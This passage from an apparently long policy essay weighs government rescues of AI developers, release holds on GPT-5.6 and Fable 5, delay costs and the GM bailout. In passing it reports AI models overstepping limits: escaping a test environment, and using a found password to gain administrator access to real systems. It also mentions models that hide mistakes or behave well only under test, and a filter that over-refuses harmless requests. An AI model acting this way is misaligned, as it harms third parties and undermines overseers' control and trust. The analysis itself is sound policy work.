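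A safeguard that removes a tenth of a dangerous ability leaves most of the danger. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model's hacking success rate was only 33.3%, so the new model was more than twice as successful even after the cut. Hacking ability seems to come partly from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

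The commercial cost is harder to measure. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot still had a competitive product, although we can't tell from this score how well the model would have done with the full data. Companies already sell models that differ by eight points on this test, so customers might not notice a loss of one or two. Leike's fear that a 10% tax could be prohibitive seems less serious if the tax is only a point or two.

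Security firms, by contrast, would pay for the ability that Moonshot reduced, because they use it to find flaws in their clients' software before criminals do. Moonshot reports that the open model of its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. Moonshot's own model scored lower, though it would have scored higher than DeepSeek's with the full data. For these customers, the 9.5-point drop is both the safety gain and the performance tax, and no better training method could separate the two. Attackers can also download DeepSeek's model, so the safety gain is smaller than the test result suggests.

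Moonshot accepted this disadvantage in a fiercely competitive market, without a rescue contract. That counts against the claim that competitors always drop safeguards that put them at a disadvantage. But the company may have been reducing its legal risk. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment, and a week before the release the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software. A government that owned a large part of Moonshot could have pushed for stronger or weaker safeguards, depending on whether its security or finance officials were in charge.

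### The case that competition rewards safety

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, Will Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the usual story about competition is backward, because pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better tools for aligning them. One such tool, Petri, uses one AI system to put a model through realistic conversations that might provoke deception, flattery, sabotage or misuse, and a second to score its behavior. Rinehart quotes Leike, now at Anthropic, as saying that the company finally had a measure of alignment it could try to improve. Scores for bad behavior fell sharply during 2025 while the models became more capable.

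The argument is stronger because, as Leike had pointed out in his earlier post, customers usually want a model that does what they ask. Human raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. A company that had skipped this training to save money would have had a much worse product. Leike called this a negative tax, meaning that alignment made the model more valuable.

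If the alignment tax is negative, a government's interest in repayment supports safety. A government that wants a high share price will want its firm to train reliable models and will have no reason to waive a duty to do so. Newer products fit this account. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the company's Sol model. A business that hands its code to an agent would surely pay for that difference.

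Sun and colleagues define the tax so that it can never fall below zero, which hides any negative tax. Under their definition, the slight improvement in the 14-billion-parameter model counts as zero tax, while the definition in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* would count it as a small gain for safety.

Still, Rinehart's evidence doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. Companies were also under pressure from governments, the press and their own staff in 2025. Rinehart reported good progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but called xAI "a different story altogether", and xAI faced the same competitors. He also accepts that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

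Leike also acknowledged that the preference for InstructGPT did not account for content restrictions, which he thought might impose an additional tax when they blocked legitimate uses. Raters choosing the more helpful answer had no reason to reward a model for refusing to help someone else.

### Whom does the safeguard protect?

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "safety" for two kinds of protection. A hospital that buys an AI agent to manage appointments wants it to follow instructions, leave patient records alone and admit when a task has failed. These are safety properties, and they fit Christiano's original description of an AI that tries to do what its user wants. The hospital will pay for them, so both the developer and any government that owns its shares have a commercial reason to provide them.

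A filter against hacking, by contrast, blocks a paying customer to protect a stranger, such as a patient at a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer. The stranger doesn't pay for the filter, and the blocked customer would be happier without it. A competitive market tends to undersupply this kind of safety, and safety conditions are meant to secure it.

Petri's scores combine behavior that annoys the user, such as flattery and false reports, with behavior that hurts other people, such as help with a crime. The overall score could therefore fall mainly because companies fixed the behavior that customers complained about. Rinehart's argument would then be right about most of what companies call alignment, but it would do little to reassure someone worried about attacks on the power grid.

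Some safeguards protect both the customer and outsiders. A bank will pay for a filter that stops its customer-service assistant from explaining how to launder money, because the bank would be embarrassed and might be sued. But it will pay only for a filter strong enough to protect itself, which may be too weak to stop a determined criminal who uses the same model elsewhere. OpenAI's monitoring of agents also protects both groups, since an agent that misbehaves can damage either the customer's files or another company's network.

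Customers also have to notice a fault before they can respond by buying something else. If a model conceals its mistakes, or behaves well only during tests, they may go on choosing it for years. It can therefore be worth requiring a rescued firm to admit outside testers, even for behavior that customers care about, because the tests give customers information they couldn't collect themselves. An owner planning to sell its shares may be less keen to publish bad results.

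A failing developer will readily promise to make its models more reliable and obedient, because it intended to do so anyway, and it can present these promises as major concessions. The government should therefore save its bargaining power for misuse filters, the removal of dangerous abilities, and holds on models that are dangerous to outsiders.

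## What a delayed release costs an AI firm

A release hold delays a firm's sales, while some other safeguards add to its daily running costs. Leike counted delay as a separate kind of alignment tax. In June 2026 the US government interrupted the sale of two leading developers' best models within two weeks of each other. It owned no shares in either company, so the cases show how long officials made a firm wait when they had no interest in repayment. Neither company has published what the wait cost.

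### A review window cut from 90 days to 30

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. Scientific American reported that companies would volunteer a model for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order does not "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to text quoted by NOTUS, a news site.

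An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* recounts that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 because of worries about American competitiveness, and that the final version had the shorter window. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

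A government with no shares to protect shortened its longest review by two thirds before any developer had gone through one. If it had owned 60% of a developer, critics would have blamed its stake for the change.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

The first test of the new approach came three weeks later, when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, and that they wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

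OpenAI started a limited preview on June 26 "at their request", according to a company post quoted by Fortune (2026). It withheld all three versions of the model, including the cheaper ones, from the general public, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The preview had 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). Government testers then examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Altman had told employees he hoped for a "couple of weeks".

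Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of who ended the hold. A source said the administration had given OpenAI permission to release, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. If officials never formally imposed the hold, they didn't have to sign anything to lift it. A rescue contract that relied on such informal requests would leave no waivers to count.

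### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available to a small group of security partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees. It announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both versions for every customer to comply at once. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed on sale.

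The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after nineteen days. This was closer to a recall than a delayed release, because customers had already had access to Fable 5 for three days.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It also promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work with government testers, and significant computing power. These commitments will continue to cost the company long after the nineteen days.

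The model came back slightly worse for some customers. The order had followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to an older model. Within days, some users complained of restricted coding and censored answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

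Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, having invested about $8 billion and committed up to $25 billion more, yet media reports said it had passed its researchers' findings to the White House. It may have been putting safety ahead of its investment, but it also sells rival models, which may have given it a reason to welcome Anthropic's trouble. One analyst quoted by Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, thought Amazon would often regard Anthropic as an enemy. A government that had rescued a developer would not have this competitive reason to welcome that developer's trouble.

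### A pause that withheld no product

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause, in August, that covered only some of the company's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

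A training pause and a release hold cost a firm money at different times. During a hold, the firm loses sales of a finished model, but its researchers can keep working on the next one. During a pause, the firm pays for computers that it isn't using for training, and it loses sales months later if the next model is late. OpenAI has given no figure for either cost.

A government that planned to sell its shares within a few months might therefore object less to a pause than to a hold, as long as investors did not expect the pause to put the firm behind its rivals. One that expected to own them for five years would have less reason to prefer either.

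### What the published accounts leave out

Neither company has published an estimate of the sales or customers it lost in June. While Fable 5 was still offline, David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Roytburg, offered the opinion that OpenAI might hesitate to launch its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue.

Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) shows that this referred to February, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, and not to the June order. Anthropic warned that action like the June order could happen again and could cause "significant reputational harm".

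Anthropic's quarterly revenue gives only a rough check on what the delay cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second. The order took effect in the last weeks of the second quarter, and Fable 5 returned on the first day of the third. Mowshowitz considered 45% disappointing for Anthropic and attributed it to unpopular Opus models, a strong competitor in OpenAI's Astra, problems with data retention and perhaps the season. He did not list the hold as a cause. Revenue clearly kept growing after the interruption, though it might have grown faster without it.

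Share prices can't show what the delay cost, because both companies were still private in June. Anthropic's shares began trading only on November 19. A government that owned a listed developer would have seen the market's estimate of its loss within minutes of the order.

### What Anthropic told investors about waiting

In the prospectus it published on October 26, Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). If that happens, a company has to either wait for the safety work or release a model it can't fully check.

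Delaying a release is expensive partly because the firm must keep paying its bills. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some contracts require minimum payments whether or not customers want the models. Mills also reported a warning that missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements, force it to repay debt early and endanger its access to computers. Anthropic can afford a delay, since Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand. A developer that had just needed a rescue might have similar contracts and almost no cash, so the same delay could bankrupt it.

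*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that stricter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated places develop and grow faster. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own and wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Managers of a rescued firm would probably make the same argument against a hold on releases that applied only to them.

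Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must weigh more than profit. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, could find no explicit rule that its board must decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes both arrangements. A government rescuing OpenAI could use that committee, but one rescuing Anthropic would do better to specify in the contract who decides on releases.

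### Why a few weeks matter

A new model earns most while it is clearly better than the alternatives. Customers will pay more for it, and some will switch from a competitor. This advantage ends when rivals catch up, and delaying the release does not slow them down. If a firm expects to lead for three months and spends one of them waiting for reviewers, it has two months left to sell the model at an advantage.

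In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best model anyone could download was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Delaying a release by three months could therefore use up a leading developer's whole lead over a model that customers can run without paying its maker. OpenAI's thirteen-day wait would be about a seventh of that lead, and Anthropic's nineteen-day wait about a fifth.

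Customers do not switch as soon as a rival matches their supplier's benchmark scores. In *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, PitchBook gives benchmark leads a "six- to 12-month half-life" but expects switching costs to last. Companies have built Anthropic's coding tool into the systems they use to test and release software, and replacing it takes work. A delayed release should therefore cost an established supplier less than a newcomer, which needs a better model to persuade customers to switch.

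### An estimate of the cost

The following calculation is based on real revenue and growth figures, but its assumptions about customers are invented. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites the $47 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic stated in May. A hypothetical developer earns $48 billion a year, or $4 billion a month. Its monthly revenue would stay flat without a new model, but with one it would grow at the pace Anthropic achieved in the third quarter, 45% in three months or about 13% a month.

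If the model launches on time, the firm takes in $4.53 billion in the first month, $5.12 billion in the second and $5.80 billion in the third. If the release is held for all three months, the firm takes in $4 billion each month, or $3.45 billion less in total.

Some of these sales are only postponed. A bank that was waiting for the better model before rewriting its old software may start the project three months later and pay the same price. Other sales are lost, because a business that finished its work in July with a competitor's model won't pay to have it done again in October. If half of the missing sales fall into each group, the firm loses about $1.7 billion in sales permanently, and receiving the other $1.7 billion three months late costs it some $22 million at 5% interest.

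The firm can also lose customers for longer than the hold. Suppose rivals take a tenth of the extra monthly revenue it would have had by the end of the hold, under one-year contracts. For a three-month hold, the firm would lose $180 million a month, or about $2.2 billion over the year.

| Length of hold | Sales missing during the hold | Part that never returns | Lost to one-year contracts | Lasting loss |
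|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.5bn | $0.3bn | $0.6bn | $0.9bn |
| 3 months | $3.5bn | $1.7bn | $2.2bn | $3.9bn |
| 6 months | $13.9bn | $6.9bn | $5.3bn | $12.2bn |

The loss rises much faster than the length of the hold. Extending a hold from one month to three more than quadruples the loss, because the firm misses the later months, when the model would have earned most. Both interruptions in June were shorter than the shortest hold in the table.

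These figures are probably too high for most firms. Anthropic's older models kept selling in June, and some of its later growth would have happened without Fable 5. If the new model brought in only half the extra revenue, every figure would halve. A developer that needs a rescue is also unlikely to be growing by 45% a quarter. At 10% a quarter, the three-month hold would cost $0.9 billion instead of $3.9 billion.

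A delay can reduce profit by less than it reduces sales, because the firm does not have to run the model for customers who never bought it. But it saves little if it must pay for the computers anyway. It might use them to serve more customers with older models, which would help if it were short of capacity. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic would have to limit usage if it were short of capacity.

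### From lost sales to the share price

A government that wants to sell its shares cares about the firm's market value, which can fall by far more than the lost sales. AllMind calculates that investors in Anthropic's last private funding round valued the company at 20.5 times its annualized revenue. If investors in the example feared that the $2.2 billion a year lost to contracts would never return, and applied the same multiple, they would value the company about $44 billion lower, more than ten times the lasting loss in the table. A government with 60% of the shares would lose about $27 billion on paper, and one with the 5% stake OpenAI proposed would lose about $2.2 billion.

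The fall would be about 4.5% of the company's value, which is plausible for bad news about growth. According to Mowshowitz, prediction markets implied that Anthropic lost about 4% of its value when it reported its third-quarter revenue. An owner who can wait for the price to recover would mostly bear the $3.9 billion.

Investors can also account for delays when they value a company. Dubach (2026) argued in *Two Anthropics* that an AI company's valuation should reflect the slower releases and fewer potential customers that result from safety limits. A government that bought shares at a price already reduced for expected delays would lose nothing extra by enforcing an ordinary delay, though it would still give up what it could have gained by waiving it.

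### When a delay pays for itself

A hold can save the firm money if it prevents an accident. Suppose the model in the example launches on time and causes a serious incident after six months, when it is bringing in an extra $4.4 billion a month. Withdrawing it for three months would cost about $13 billion in sales. If compensation and customers who leave for good cost another $17 billion, the incident would cost the firm about $30 billion in total.

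A one-month hold, which costs $0.9 billion, would then be worthwhile for the firm if it lowered the chance of the incident by 3 percentage points. A three-month hold would have to lower it by 13 points and a six-month hold by about 41. An owner interested only in money could therefore accept a short review of a risky model, but would have to be very worried to accept a long one. The public might still have good reason to want the long review, since these figures leave out any harm the firm never pays for.

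Insurance might not cover the $30 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or buy nothing. A major accident could have the same effect on many more customers.

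The events of 2026 provide little evidence that a hold prevented such an accident. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration that had alarmed officials about Fable 5. If so, taking Fable 5 offline protected hardly anyone, and it deprived security teams of a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but dozens of security executives said in a signed letter that the ability was normal for any model built to write secure code.

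Some dangerous incidents happen before release. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. A release hold would not have prevented these incidents, because the models were still in testing. Stricter control of the tests or a pause like OpenAI's might have prevented them.

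The timing of a review also affects its cost. OpenAI had been showing officials its plans before launch and could serve about twenty partners during its thirteen-day wait. Anthropic had no time to prepare its customers and earned nothing from Fable 5 for nineteen days. The two cases involved different agencies and different complaints, so they can't prove that early review is cheaper. But if a rescue contract gave reviewers the model a month before the planned launch, while the firm was still finishing its own tests, a one-month review would not have to delay the launch.

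## How the US Treasury behaved as owner of General Motors

The US government owned no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic when it made them wait in June 2026, but it had once owned most of General Motors. The Treasury put $49.5 billion into the carmaker and sold its last shares in December 2013 at a loss of more than $10 billion. It attached conditions to the money, none of which concerned the safety of GM's cars. Auditors followed the investment closely, so readers can check what became of most of the conditions.

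### From emergency loan to majority stake

The Bush administration lent GM $13.4 billion in December 2008 and told it to produce a plan for survival. President Obama rejected GM's February 2009 plan and demanded a more aggressive one, then lent another $6 billion while the company worked on it. GAO's *Financial Assistance* (2010) reports that the Treasury's auto team had concluded that GM's leaders resisted change, and that in March it asked the company to replace its chief executive, Rick Wagoner. GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1, and the Treasury supplied another $30.1 billion. In July a new company bought most of the old one's assets and left most of its debts behind.

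In return for its money, the Treasury received 60.8% of the new company's common shares, $2.1 billion of preferred shares and a promise to repay $6.7 billion. It also chose 10 of the 13 directors, five of whom had sat on the old board. The government had been toughest before it owned any shares, when it was lending to a company about to run out of cash.

GM repaid the loan in April 2010. GAO noted that the money came from an escrow account that the US and Canadian governments had funded during the restructuring. GM was therefore largely returning public money it had not needed to spend. After that, the Treasury could recover most of the rest of its investment only by selling its common shares in GM.

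### How far the share price had to rise

GAO calculated the break-even price by dividing the money the Treasury had not yet recovered by the number of shares it still owned. For the shares held before the first sale, GAO subtracted $2.1 billion for the preferred shares and $6.8 billion in loan repayments from $49.5 billion. That left $40.6 billion to recover from 912 million shares, or about $45 a share.

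In November 2010 GM sold shares to the public for the first time since its bankruptcy. The Treasury sold 412 million of its own at $33 and received $13.5 billion after fees. Each share brought in about $12 less than the break-even price, so the Treasury would have to sell the rest above that price to recover its investment.

| Date | Still to recover | Shares left | Break-even price | Market price |
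|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the November 2010 sale | $40.6bn | 912m | $45 | $33 (sale price) |
| After that sale | $27.1bn | 500m | $54 | $34 |
| Early 2013, after GM bought back 200m shares | $21.6bn | 300m | $72 | $28 |
| September 2013 | $15.8bn | 101m | $156 | $36 |

The last row comes from GAO's *Auto Industry Financing Program* (2013), which used a slightly broader count of the aid, $51 billion. Other methods give somewhat different break-even prices. *Federal government to sell GM shares* (Krisher, 2012) reported a price of about $70 after the buyback, because the Treasury also counted dividends and interest as money recovered.

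The break-even price rose to $156 because the Treasury kept selling shares below it. The rise does not mean that GM's business had got worse, and GM's shares were worth more in September 2013 than in the first sale. With so few shares left, no plausible price could have recovered the rest of the money. If a minister treats the break-even price as a goal, every sale below that price will raise it further.

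The Treasury sold its last shares on December 9, 2013. It had recovered about $39 billion, roughly $10.5 billion less than it had put in. The official loss rose to $11.2 billion the following year, after the Treasury wrote off an $826 million claim against the old company.

### Goals that competed

The Treasury had promised to leave GM quickly, get the best return and make the company strong. GAO found these goals reasonable but said they could conflict. In a 2011 GAO interview, *The Government's Investment in GM & Chrysler*, the agency's Nikki Clowers said analysts expected the shares to reach $40 to $50 over the following year. To get the best return, the Treasury would probably have kept its shares for longer, but leaving quickly meant selling them.

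Officials told GAO that they tried to balance the goals but had no strict formula. The auto team recommended how many shares to sell in 2010, the Treasury secretary decided, and officials described the result as a judgment call. A judgment call is defensible for a share sale, because nobody can know next year's price, but it would be much harder to defend for a safety condition. If officials have no rule for weighing a hold on a release against a share price, an outsider can't tell whether they gave the hold too little weight.

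The Treasury took great care over the price when it sold its GM shares. It hired the investment bank Lazard to examine GM's forecasts and the assumptions behind them, and it negotiated a fee of 0.75% with the banks that sold the shares, when 2% to 3% was normal. GM first expected a price of $26 to $29 a share, but strong demand let the sellers raise it to $33. Officials also worried that if the price jumped after the sale, they could be accused of having sold too cheaply.

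The Treasury paid for expert advice on what GM was worth, but its officials did not comment on the operating risks that came up during the preparations, because they did not want to give opinions on GM's problems or how to solve them. GAO took this as confirmation that the Treasury was keeping its promise not to interfere, and GM's managers agreed that the Treasury had behaved like a typical large shareholder.

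This silence did little harm at a carmaker because the risks were mostly to investors. An AI developer preparing to sell shares might list among its operating risks that its newest model can break into computer networks. A government owner that followed the GM example would say nothing about that risk, even though its advisers had probably read the documents describing it. To prevent that, the rescue contract would have to give a safety agency access to those documents and a duty to act on them.

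The Treasury was also secretive because it wanted a good price. It did not publish how many shares it had considered selling, and officials planned to disclose only as much of their strategy as necessary, since traders could use the information against them. GAO accepted that some secrecy was justified but wanted as much openness as possible. A government rescuing an AI firm would face the same difficulty if the terms required it to announce its plans to sell whenever it proposed a waiver.

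### What happened to each condition

GAO described the conditions in a November 2009 report. Treasury officials told GAO that they had set the conditions partly to protect the government's money and partly to reflect the administration's views on the responsible use of public funds. GM itself set the restructuring targets in the table, as part of the plan the government had required.

| Condition or target | What GM had to do | What happened |
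|---|---|---|
| Brands and models | Cut to 4 brands and 34 models in 2010 | Kept |
| Dealers | Cut to 3,605 in 2010 | Missed, with 4,458 left at the end of the year |
| US factories and staff | Cut to 31 plants in 2012 and 63,000 employees in 2014 | Partly done by the end of 2010, with 40 plants and 76,562 employees |
| US production | Use "best efforts" to build at least 90% of the planned volume at home | Kept, according to GM, then waived in December 2012 |
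| Executive pay | Follow the pay rules in the rescue law | In force until the Treasury left, but with generous approvals |
| Corporate jets | Do without them | Waived in December 2012 |
| Expenses | Have a policy on travel, events and parties, and certify each month that GM followed it | Monthly certificate waived in December 2012 |
| Controls, notices and inspection | Keep records of compliance and let the Treasury inspect the books | Waived in December 2012 |
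| Pensions | Report missed contributions and other trouble | Not among the loan clauses waived in December 2012 |

Congress was partly responsible for GM missing its target for cutting dealers. GM wanted fewer dealers so that each could sell more cars. Many of those it dropped complained to their representatives, and Treasury officials told GAO that members of Congress called them frequently about dealership closings. Congress then passed a law giving the dropped dealers a right to binding arbitration. GM took some back because of the arbitration and others by choice. Politicians thus weakened a target that would have helped the government recover its money, the reverse of what critics of government stakes in AI companies expect.

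GM's promise on production was weak from the start. GM only had to make commercially reasonable efforts to reach 90% of the volume in its own business plan. If it had planned to build fewer cars in the United States, the minimum would have been lower. Chrysler's condition was based on its actual production in 2008, which it could not revise. An AI firm's release hold could have the same defect as GM's promise if it required only "reasonable efforts" to complete the tests in the firm's own safety plan.

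The Treasury also had few people to check on GM. Its auto team shrank from 12 professional staff to four by November 2009. Officials argued that monitoring a company took fewer people than restructuring one. They planned to read GM's monthly reports and warn its managers about anything worrying, but they had no authority to order specific changes. GAO was concerned that the shrinking team might lack the expertise to protect the government's investment and choose the right time to sell. To enforce a safety condition on an AI developer, the government would need to keep or add staff after the rescue, because each new model would require another review.

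### Waivers in the same letter as a share sale

On December 18, 2012, GM agreed to buy back 200 million shares from the Treasury for $5.5 billion. In the letter setting out the sale, the Treasury irrevocably waived six clauses of its loan agreement with GM. General Motors' *Form 8-K UST Treasury Stock* (2012) reproduces the letter, signed by Timothy Massad, an assistant secretary of the Treasury. The letter released GM from its promise on US production, which the loan agreement called the "Vitality Commitment", and from the restrictions on aircraft. The Treasury also gave up its rights to inspect GM's property and books and to receive regular financial information as a shareholder.

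The Treasury still held 300 million shares, about 19% of the company, and sold them over the following year. These conditions therefore ended while the government still had a financial interest in the company.

GM paid $27.50 a share when the market price was $25.49, so the Treasury received about $400 million more than it would have at the market price. The letter lists the waivers of the conditions as "further consideration" for the sale, which means they were part of the bargain. But GM officials gave GAO other reasons for paying extra. They wanted investors to know when the government would leave, they hoped to lose the nickname "Government Motors", which they thought put customers off, and the purchase would raise earnings per share. Nobody has shown how much of the $400 million, if any, paid for the waivers.

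Even so, this is the most direct connection between repayment and a waiver in the rescue. The same official approved both in the same document. Giving a separate agency the sole right to waive conditions would have prevented this.

The waivers probably changed little at first. Krisher reported that GM said it had already exceeded the production requirement and would continue to do so for the foreseeable future, and that it had no immediate plans to buy or lease a jet. A condition that a company already meets still matters because circumstances can change, and GM could now move production abroad without breaking its agreement with the Treasury. Safety conditions are especially easy to undervalue while a company is meeting them. A rescued AI developer might pass every review for two years with harmless models, persuade the government that the reviews were a formality, and then build a dangerous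 model.

The Treasury also gave up several ways of checking on GM while some of the conditions remained. Its loan agreement had required a GM officer to certify every month that the company was following its expense policy. The letter waived six clauses, including the one containing this duty, but did not mention the policy itself. Another of the six covered internal controls and record-keeping. Such waivers make later non-enforcement more likely, because officials are less likely to find out about a breach.

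The letter did not end the limits on pay. Congress had written them into law, so the Treasury could not simply waive them, and they stayed in force until it sold its last shares. Dan Akerson, GM's chief executive, complained that they made it harder to recruit. The loan agreement also let the Treasury make GM recover any bonus it paid to senior staff in breach of the rules. GM seems to have disliked the pay limits more than any other condition, but they lasted longest, which supports the case for putting an AI firm's release hold in a statute as well as in the rescue contract.

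### Strict on pay in 2009, generous in 2012

A law could keep the pay limits in place, but officials still decided how strict they would be. In 2009 the Special Master required GMAC, GM's former finance arm, to cut its top staff's total pay by $413 million, or more than 85%, from the year before. He required Citigroup to cut its cash payments by 96%, according to GAO.

Three years later his successor was much more accommodating. SIGTARP's *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies* (2013) examined pay decisions for 69 senior employees at GM, the insurer AIG, and GMAC, by then renamed Ally. The Treasury approved all 18 raises the companies requested, Insurance Journal (2013) reported. It allowed 68 of the 69 employees at least $1 million, according to HousingWire, and 37 of them at least $3 million. Sixteen received $5 million or more. DS News counted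 nine of those at AIG, four at Ally and only three at GM.

Patricia Geoghegan, the acting Special Master, disputed these conclusions. SIGTARP had accused her of sidestepping her office's guideline that pay should not exceed the midpoint for similar jobs at similar companies. She replied that average pay for AIG's top 25 employees was at the 48th percentile, just below the midpoint, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2013). Both could be right, since many of those employees could be paid above the midpoint even if the average was below it. She also called it "misleading" to say that her office had no criteria for approving pay packages without long-term restricted stock, which executives cannot sell for some years.

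The dispute about numbers does not explain why officials became more generous. Geoghegan herself had cited repayment as a reason to keep the companies competitive, and the Treasury's 2009 pay rule listed the return to taxpayers among the principles the Special Master should weigh. Officials who considered repayment were therefore following their instructions. If a government wants its safety agency to ignore the share price, it should not make recovering public money one of the agency's goals.

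Other explanations may also be partly true. The public outcry over bonuses had faded by 2012. The companies were also healthier. GM had reported a profit of $9.3 billion for 2011, which gave it a better argument for normal pay than it had in bankruptcy. A government that owned no shares might have relaxed the pay limits for those reasons alone.

SIGTARP, the auditor, had little power to stop the Treasury. After its January 2012 report, it recommended that the Treasury adopt firmer criteria and procedures, and a year later it found no meaningful reform. SIGTARP's head told Congress that the Treasury had not implemented 50 of the office's 114 recommendations on the rescue program as a whole (Romero, 2013). An inspector general can publish such findings, but the owner can publish a reply and continue as before. Outside reviewers of an AI model would also have little power to stop a launch unless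 the contract required their approval.

### A tax rule for a company the Treasury owned

The Treasury owned GM and also wrote the country's detailed tax rules. A company that loses money can usually deduct those losses from its profits in later years. Section 382 of the tax code sharply limits these deductions if most of the company changes hands, to stop profitable firms from buying failed ones just to reduce their own taxes. The rescue and the later sale of the government's shares could have triggered this limit at GM. The Treasury issued a series of notices declaring that its own purchases and sales of shares in rescued companies would not trigger the limit.

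In *Can the Treasury Exempt Companies It Owns from Taxes?* (2011), J. Mark Ramseyer, a law professor at Harvard, and Eric Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, argued that the Treasury had no legal or economic justification for the notices exempting companies in which it held shares. They calculated that GM had $45 billion of old losses to deduct. They also argued that the notices hid part of the cost of the rescue from the public, because the tax GM avoided did not appear as aid.

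The Treasury argued that Congress had aimed the limit at investors who trade in tax losses, not at a government that buys shares to stop a collapse. It also relied on the 2008 rescue law, which let it issue the guidance it needed to run the program. A practical argument for the exemption is that losing a valuable deduction would have weakened GM, which might then have needed more public money. The notices also covered other rescued companies, including Citigroup, so the Treasury did not create the exemption for GM alone.

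A rough calculation shows how the ruling could help the Treasury recover its investment but leave the public worse off. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, deductions of $45 billion would save GM about $15.8 billion in tax. If investors valued the saving in full and the Treasury owned 60.8% of the shares, its stake would gain about $9.6 billion and the other owners would gain $6.2 billion. But the government would lose the whole $15.8 billion in tax, so the public would be $6.2 billion worse off overall. Investors would actually have paid less than the full amount, because GM would use the deductions over many years, which would make the exchange even worse for the government.

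The ruling offered no gain to the government's total budget, but officials who wanted the rescue to show a smaller loss would have had a strong reason to issue it, because the gain appeared in the share price while the cost was spread over years of lost tax receipts. It is therefore better evidence that officials wanted to reach a visible break-even price than that they wanted to protect public money in general. It is also more relevant to AI safety than most of the GM story, because a government body applied a general rule differently to a company in which it held shares. Still, the Treasury may have acted mainly to keep GM strong, and the notices do not show which motive was more important.

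### Pensions and the owner's other duties

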